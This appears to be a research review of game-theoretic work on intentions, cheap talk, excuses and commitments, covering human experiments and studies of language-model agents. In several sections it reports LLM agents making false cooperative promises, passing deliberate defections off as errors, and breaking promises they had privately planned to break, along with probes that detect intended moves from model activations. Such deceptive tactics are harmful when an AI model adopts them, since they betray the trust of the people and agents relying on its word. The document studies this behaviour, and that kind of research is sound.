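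An agent that dislikes inequality and one that continues a pattern behave the same way in both situations, but they would behave differently if A started 10 units richer. Returning A's help would then increase the inequality, so a B that dislikes inequality would stop returning it.

Huynh and colleagues try to explain why models behave as they do, but they also state that the behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions. A program given only the moves cannot choose between the rows of the table.

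### Inference or familiar patterns

On one reading of the evidence, models infer what their partner meant and act on it, though not very reliably. GPT-4 became more forgiving when the only change was an added sentence about mistakes. Claude agents cooperated more with a partner that apologised, and altering a model's internal estimate of its opponent changed its moves. Copying the partner's last move would not explain any of these results.

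Alternatively, models may continue familiar patterns of play and talk about intentions because people do. Human writing is full of characters who forgive accidents and accept apologies, so words such as "mistake" and "sorry" could produce forgiveness without any estimate of what the partner meant. Agents' moves also don't always match what they say. When Ufeoshi and colleagues told Mistral agents only that one had exploited the other, both agents apologised and then defected in all 30 trials.

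Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested for memorised play by changing the payoffs and the names of the moves in well-known games. They report that models had limited sensitivity to the changed incentives. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, most models scored between the mid-50s and low 60s against an opponent that alternated between defecting and cooperating. The researchers attribute these scores to the models recognising the pattern, but a model could have scored the maximum of 64 without recognising it, by defecting in every round.

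Han and colleagues provide the most direct support for the second reading. They compared how much an agent's next move depended on its own last move and on its partner's. In all five models, the agent's own last move had more influence, as one would expect if the model were continuing the pattern of its earlier moves. Qwen3 235B was slightly less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated.

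However, some of this persistence may come from the instructions. Han and colleagues told half the agents to be cooperative and half to be selfish, then combined their games. Qwen3 agents cooperated 68 to 91 percentage points more often, depending on the payoff size, when told to be selfish. If one agent cooperates 90% of the time and another 10%, and neither responds to earlier moves, their combined record still shows cooperation 82% of the time after an agent's own cooperation and 18% after its own defection.

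Pal and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the previous round into the prompt themselves, and their results suggest the opposite. When only one player had cooperated in that round, every model except GPT-4o was more likely to cooperate if that player was its partner rather than the model itself, though the difference was slight for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For those models, the partner's move therefore mattered at least as much as the model's own.

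The two readings predict different results if the words in a prompt stay the same and only the numbers change. Suppose B learns that A means to help 95% of the time, has just failed to help, and will return B's next help only if the failure was a slip. The error rate is one move in a hundred in one version of the prompt and one in ten in the other. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a slip is 16% in the first version and 68% in the second, so B gains by forgiving only in the second.

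A model that infers A's intention and chooses the move that earns more should refuse in the first version and help in the second, while one that reacts to the word "error" should give the same reply in both. In separate runs, researchers could ask the model to estimate the probability of a slip. If its estimate rises but its move stays the same, the model can make the inference but does not act on it.

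A prompt's wording could also conflict with its evidence about what A intended. One prompt might mention that mistakes are common but state that A's latest move went as planned. Another might avoid words such as "mistake" and report only that A selected one move and the computer carried out the other. A model that infers intentions should blame A in the first case and excuse A in the second.

A model might pass all these tests because it had learned from human writing how to weigh accidents against bad intentions. It would still be inferring intentions if its replies followed the probabilities in new games and unfamiliar wordings. But a selfish player would forgive at the same threshold, so passing these tests would not show whether the model also rewards good intentions when it has nothing to gain. Researchers would need the one-round test for that, because a selfish player never returns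 help in it.

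## Stated intentions, lies and exploitation

In the tests proposed above, the researcher tells B what A meant. Usually B has only A's word for it. A can say "I will help" before a move or "I meant to help" after one, and neither statement directly lowers A's payoff or commits A to anything. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

### When to believe a free message

Cheap talk does not affect payoffs directly, but it can change what the listener does, which gives the speaker a reason to tell the truth or to lie. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two properties that make a statement about one's plans believable. The statement is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker gains by carrying out the plan once the listener believes it.

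In a single round of the helping game, A's promise "I will help" has neither property. B's help is worth 3 to A whatever A plans to do, so A wants B to believe the promise even if it is false. If B believes it and helps, A still gains 1 by refusing to help.

| Statement | Self-signalling? | Self-committing? |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm going to the Italian restaurant", to a friend who wants to eat together | Yes | Yes |
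| "I will hunt stag", in Farrell and Rabin's stag hunt | No | Yes |
| "I will help as long as you do", in the repeated helping game with δ above 1/3 | No | Yes |
| "I will help", in a single round of the helping game | No | No |

In this stag hunt, each hunter gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt rabbits. A hunter who hunts rabbits while the other hunts stag gets 8, so even someone planning to hunt rabbits wants the other to hunt stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann therefore concluded that a promise to hunt stag is not credible. Farrell and Rabin recognize the strength of his argument but suspect that talking would still help the hunters.

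*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a good record can also make a speaker credible. Duffy and Feltovich (2005), in *Words, Deeds and Lies*, compared records with promises in an experiment with 240 people who changed partners every round. One player announced a move, and the other saw the announcement and that player's move in the previous round with someone else. In their stag hunt, hunting rabbits paid the same whatever the partner did, so nobody had a reason to lie.

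| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Announced cooperation and then cooperated | 45% | 92% |
| Announced defection but then cooperated | 14% | 22% |
| Announcement matched the move | 56% | 89% |
| Previous move matched the move | 73% | 89% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, players' previous moves predicted what they would do next better than their announcements did. The announcements still carried some information, although in theory a selfish player has no reason to be truthful. When partners could also see the previous announcement, and so catch a lie, players kept 55% of their promises to cooperate.

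### Why rewarding good intentions invites lies

An excuse raises the same problem after the move. Suppose everyone who fails to help by accident says "I meant to help", and a share L of those who refuse on purpose say it too. If B hears the excuse, the probability that it is true is

εp / [εp + (1 − ε)(1 − p)L],

where p is again B's earlier confidence that A would mean to help. With p = 0.8 and an error rate of 0.1, the result depends heavily on how common lying is.

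| Share of deliberate refusers who give the excuse, L | Probability that the excuse is true |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 47% |
| 1 | 31% |

If forgiving is worthwhile whenever the probability of a slip is above 1/3, as in the earlier example, B should accept the excuse as long as L is below about 0.89. But once B accepts it, a selfish A can refuse and apologise every round, gaining 3 each time while B loses 1. More agents then have a reason to lie, and L rises. When everyone gives the excuse, B learns nothing from it and has to judge from A's moves alone.

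A has a reason to fake good intentions because B rewards them. If B responded only to moves, A would have no reason to make excuses, but B would also punish honest accidents.

### How honest people are about their intentions

Arechar, Dreber and colleagues tested such excuses with 312 people in Nottingham in a 2016 paper, *Communicating Intentions in Noisy Repeated Games*. They published the study in 2017 as *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*. The error rate and continuation probability were the same as in Rand and colleagues' experiment. But the researchers had each player send a message stating which move they had chosen, instead of showing players what their partner had really intended. Players could lie, and their partners saw only the message and the executed move.

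| | Benefit/cost 1.5 | Benefit/cost 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation without messages | 25% | 33% |
| Cooperation with messages | 21% | 44% |
| Messages that were honest | 68% | 78% |
| Defections that really were accidents, when the partner claimed to have cooperated | 8% | 24% |
| Players who cooperated after such a claim | 14% | 33% |

Most messages were honest, though more than 90% of players lied at least once. Nearly all the lies came from players who defected and claimed to have cooperated. Players who defected on purpose admitted it about 60% of the time.

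Messages increased cooperation at the higher ratio. The published abstract reports that they reduced it at the lower ratio, but the evidence for this is weaker. In the 2016 version, overall cooperation at the lower ratio fell from 25% to 21%, which is not statistically significant, and cooperation in the first round of each game fell from 39% to 28%, which is only marginally significant.

Arechar and colleagues attribute the difference to the incentives to cooperate. At the higher ratio, cooperation can be an equilibrium even when intentions are hidden, so players who say they are cooperating may have a selfish reason to cooperate. At the lower ratio, simple strategies cannot sustain cooperation, so a claim to have cooperated is hard to believe and may make players more suspicious.

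Even at the higher ratio, three-quarters of the excuses were false. They were still informative, because 24% of the defections that came with an excuse were accidents, compared with only about 10% of all defections at that ratio. Players gave the excuses limited weight. When a partner's message and executed move differed, players' next moves matched the message 34% of the time, compared with 82% for the visible intentions in Rand and colleagues' experiment.

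Players also considered the partner's record. At the higher ratio, 52% forgave a defection that came with an excuse if the partner had cooperated in the previous round, but only 16% did if the partner had defected and given the same excuse in that round too. If the partner had cooperated in the previous round but admitted that the latest defection was deliberate, 32% forgave it.

At the higher ratio, players who always opened by cooperating and saying so earned 0.99 points per round, compared with 0.87 for the others. They lost more than other players when a partner's first excuse was a lie, but gained more when it was true, because they were more willing to keep cooperating. At the lower ratio, players who always opened by defecting and claiming to have cooperated earned 0.45, compared with 0.25 for the others.

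The timing of messages also affects cooperation. In *Negotiating Cooperation under Uncertainty* (Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024), talking before the game was enough to keep cooperation high when players could see each other's moves accurately, but when they could not, they had to keep talking during the game to sustain it.

People may need less reassurance from an AI partner than from a human one. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 as their partner. One chat before the game raised cooperation with the AI from 49% to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. Given the same opportunity to chat, people tended to reciprocate with a human partner but to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. Unconditional cooperation did them little harm because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, but a deceptive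 model could exploit it.

### Honest and deceptive language-model agents

In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube gave copies of Gemma-3-12B different private instructions to create neutral, benevolent and deceptive agents. Neutral agents were given no aim besides their own payoff. Benevolent agents were told to value their opponent's payoff as much as their own and avoid deceiving anyone, but to defend themselves against exploitation. Deceptive agents were told to put their own payoff first and were allowed to consider misleading their opponent.

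Pairs of agents played 30 rounds of a simultaneous prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, and one move in ten went wrong. The agents knew that errors could happen but not how often. After choosing a move, each agent could write one sentence, which its opponent read before the next round. Each pairing played 15 games with messages and 15 without. The table shows the results with messages.

| | Neutral | Benevolent | Deceptive |
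|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative signals that were lies | 1.1% | 0% | 84% |
| Payoff per round against a neutral agent | 2.33 | 2.34 | 1.69 |
| Payoff per round against a benevolent agent | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| Payoff per round against a deceptive agent | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.45 |

A lie here means promising to cooperate and then defecting, or passing off a deliberate defection as an error. Deceptive agents promised cooperation in most rounds whether or not they then cooperated, so their messages carried almost no information about their next move. Tirapongprasert and colleagues measured this information in bits, where one bit is enough to determine which of two equally likely moves an agent will make. Messages from neutral and benevolent agents carried about 0.5 bits, while those from deceptive agents carried 0.02.

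Neutral agents became more forgiving when they could talk, and returned to cooperation after mutual defection more than twice as often. Tirapongprasert and colleagues suggest that honest messages let agents distinguish accidents from exploitation, but agents may also have used them to agree to cooperate again. In one game, two neutral agents had both defected twice when one wrote that it was defecting in that round but hoped they could cooperate from then on. Both cooperated in the next round. The agent had admitted that it was defecting deliberately, so its partner was not forgiving an accident.

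Deceptive agents did badly because their partners could stop cooperating with them. In the table, they earn less than the other two types of agent against every type of opponent. Tirapongprasert and colleagues used these payoffs to simulate a population in which the more successful types spread. They repeated the calculation 2,000 times with resampled games to allow for chance. Without messages, a population of deceptive agents could resist the other types in 26% of repetitions. With messages, deceptive agents died out and benevolent agents most often took over, resisting the other types in 70% of repetitions.

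Against neutral opponents, however, the benevolent agents earned only 0.01 more per round than neutral agents did. They also meant to cooperate in only a third of rounds, so the instruction to care about their opponent did not make them very cooperative.

### Reading an intention from inside the model

A deceptive agent's partner sees only its messages and moves, but researchers can also examine the model's internal activity. Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded this activity as the agent stated its chosen move, before any error could reverse that move. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish promises broken because the agent chose to defect from promises broken because an error reversed its choice to cooperate.

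Given one case of each kind, the classifier always rated the deliberate defection as more likely to be deliberate. A classifier that used only facts from the prompt, such as the agent's instructions and the earlier moves, got 76% of such pairs right. One that used the words of the message got 65%, and one that used the words of the agent's private reasoning did no better than chance.

An error had reversed an intention to cooperate in only 25 of the 1,261 promises in this comparison. A perfect score on so few cases is not conclusive, because a classifier that misjudged an average of one such case in ten would still get all 25 right about 7% of the time.

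The result also may not show an intention to deceive. The classifier may have detected only that the model was about to write "Defect" instead of "Cooperate", because the recording came from the point where the agent states its move. That is enough to identify the intended move, which is useful when an agent's excuse is in doubt. But an honest agent that planned to defect and admit it might produce the same activity. To identify deception, the classifier would have to distinguish this agent from one that planned to lie.

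### When help cannot be withheld

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also had groups of four agents play a public goods game based on Cleanup, where apples grow only if someone removes waste. In each round, every agent either harvested or cleaned. Harvesters shared the apples equally, while cleaners got nothing that round. Waste grew by 8 units per round and each cleaner removed 4, so two cleaners could keep it steady.

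The table shows average payoffs per round when one agent joined three of another type.

| Group | Newcomer, without messages | Newcomer, with messages | Each of the other three, without messages | Each of the other three, with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 |

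When agents could exchange messages, a deceptive agent among benevolent agents earned nearly twice the payoff it did without messages, and everyone else earned less. Deceptive agents had pledged to clean in 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. The other agents cleaned more often than they did without messages, which left more apples for the deceiver. A neutral newcomer also did well among benevolent agents without messages, but lost this advantage with them, since neutral agents almost never lied.

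In the two-player game, a deceived agent can refuse to help the deceiver without harming anyone else. In the group, cleaning benefits everyone who harvests, so if the three honest agents stop cleaning to punish the deceiver, they also destroy their own supply of apples. They can identify the deceiver but cannot exclude it, so knowing its intention is of little use to them.

The agents' prompts listed what each group member had done in earlier rounds, so the other agents could have checked the deceiver's pledges, though perhaps no single agent had enough reason to challenge them. Tirapongprasert and colleagues did not test whether a targeted punishment, such as a fine or exclusion from the harvest, would have removed the deceiver's advantage.

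### Planned lies and repeated exploitation

Gemma's deceptive agents lied after researchers had invited them to consider lying. Other models break promises without such an invitation. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public promises to nine models in one-round games. The models broke 56.6% of the promises, mostly without mentioning it. But they had not chosen these promises, and breaking one sometimes helped the agent without hurting the group.

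In *When Agents Lie* (2026), the same group let agents make their own promises. Five agents played ten rounds of a game. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a move in turn and then chose its actual move in private. The agents then saw everyone's moves and rated how much they trusted each other agent. A broken promise counted as planned if the agent's private plan named a different move from the one it announced and the agent then followed the plan.

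The three models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, broke promises at very different rates from game to game. Claude kept every promise in a game where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member, but broke 62% when one agent had to volunteer for a task that lowered its own reward. GPT-5.2 broke between 15% and 97% of its promises, depending on the game, and Llama between 10% and 99%. In the cases where models broke promises most often, they had planned more than 90% of the breaks, except that GPT-5.2 had planned under 5% of its breaks in the volunteering game.

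A private plan is text that the model wrote on request, so it may not show what led to the move. The instructions may also have encouraged planned lies, because agents were told to maximise their own outcome and were asked separately what they would do and what they would say.

Experience sometimes made agents more honest. In the diner's dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering an expensive meal, but all do better if everyone orders a cheap one. Claude agents playing each other broke every promise in the first round and only 6% in the second. GPT-5.2 agents broke at least 90% of their promises throughout.

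When researchers put Claude and GPT-5.2 in the same game, both at first promised to order cheap meals but ordered expensive ones. Within four rounds, they were truthfully announcing the expensive meals. They came to trust each other's announcements, with trust ratings rising from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they did not start to cooperate. Their payoffs stayed at 2, the amount each gets when everyone orders an expensive meal.

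Llama fared worse because it acted on what the other agents said. When they promised to order cheap meals, Llama usually ordered one, and they then ordered expensive ones. The table shows average payoffs when one Llama agent joined four agents of another model and announced its intention first.

| The other four agents | Llama's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
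| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.02 | 2.62 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted all ten, even though the others' lies were visible to Llama. Llama earned even less when it announced last, after receiving everyone else's promises. An agent that cannot judge whether promises are credible can do worse when it receives more of them.

However, agents can break promises often without doing much harm. Five Llama agents playing each other broke 98% of their promises in the same game by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones. They earned 2.99 each, almost the maximum for full cooperation.

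### Asking for a commitment when unsure

If B cannot tell whether A's promise is sincere, B can ask A to put something at stake. *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals* describes commitment as the reverse of intention recognition, because an agent that commits reveals its own intention.

Suppose an agent in the helping game that accepts a commitment and then refuses to help must pay the other player compensation D. If the other player helps, the agent earns 2 by keeping the promise and 3 − D by breaking it, so the promise is self-committing when D is above 1. If D is above 3, an agent that intends to refuse would rather decline the commitment and not play, for a payoff of 0, so accepting also reliably signals an intention to help. The contracts that language models designed for each other work in a similar way.

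But arranging a commitment can reduce an agent's payoff. If B gives up K to set one up and both then help, B gets 2 − K and A gets 2. A therefore does better by waiting for someone else to propose the commitment. If many agents wait, those who propose may die out.

Han, Santos and colleagues (2015), in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*, propose using commitments only when they are needed. Their agent plays a one-round prisoner's dilemma as follows:

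1. It predicts whether its partner intends to cooperate, and estimates how confident it is in this prediction.
2. If its confidence is above a threshold, it relies on the prediction and makes the same move as it expects from its partner.
3. Otherwise, it pays to propose a commitment. It cooperates if the partner accepts, and does not play if the partner declines.

The helping game shows where a sensible threshold might lie. Suppose B expects A to help with probability y, and A would certainly honour a commitment. Helping without one gives B an average of 2y − (1 − y) = 3y − 1, while arranging one gives B 2 − K. B does better without the commitment if

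y > 1 − K/3.

If a commitment costs 0.3 to arrange, B should rely on its own judgement only when it is more than 90% sure of A. At a cost of 0.9, being 70% sure is enough.

Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 agents. Some combined prediction with commitment, and others always cooperated, always defected, or always proposed commitments. There were also two kinds of free-rider. One kind accepted commitments and then broke them, and the other cooperated only if someone else had paid to arrange a commitment. With a benefit of 4 and a cost of 1, the agents that combined prediction with commitment were the most common over a wide range of thresholds.

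The agents did best with an intermediate threshold. If it was too low, they trusted poor predictions and free-riders exploited them, and if it was too high, they paid for commitments they did not need. Combining the two methods increased cooperation most where commitments alone work badly, which is when they are expensive to arrange or the compensation is low.

These results depend on the agent knowing how reliable its predictions are. Han and colleagues assume that accuracy is proportional to confidence, so in their main example a prediction made with 30% confidence is right 30% of the time. With only two possible intentions, an agent could do better by assuming the opposite of such a prediction. Agents in the model also cannot learn to fake the signs that predictions rely on, as the deceptive Gemma agents did with their messages.

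The later paper *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* examines agents that accept commitments but never give up payoff to arrange them. In one-round games, agents that propose commitments need these free-riders' help against defectors, unless they know beforehand who intends to accept. In repeated games with errors, agents can also give up some payoff to apologise and be forgiven. If an apology requires them to give up too little, the free-riders exploit the agents that propose commitments, take over the population and reduce cooperation.
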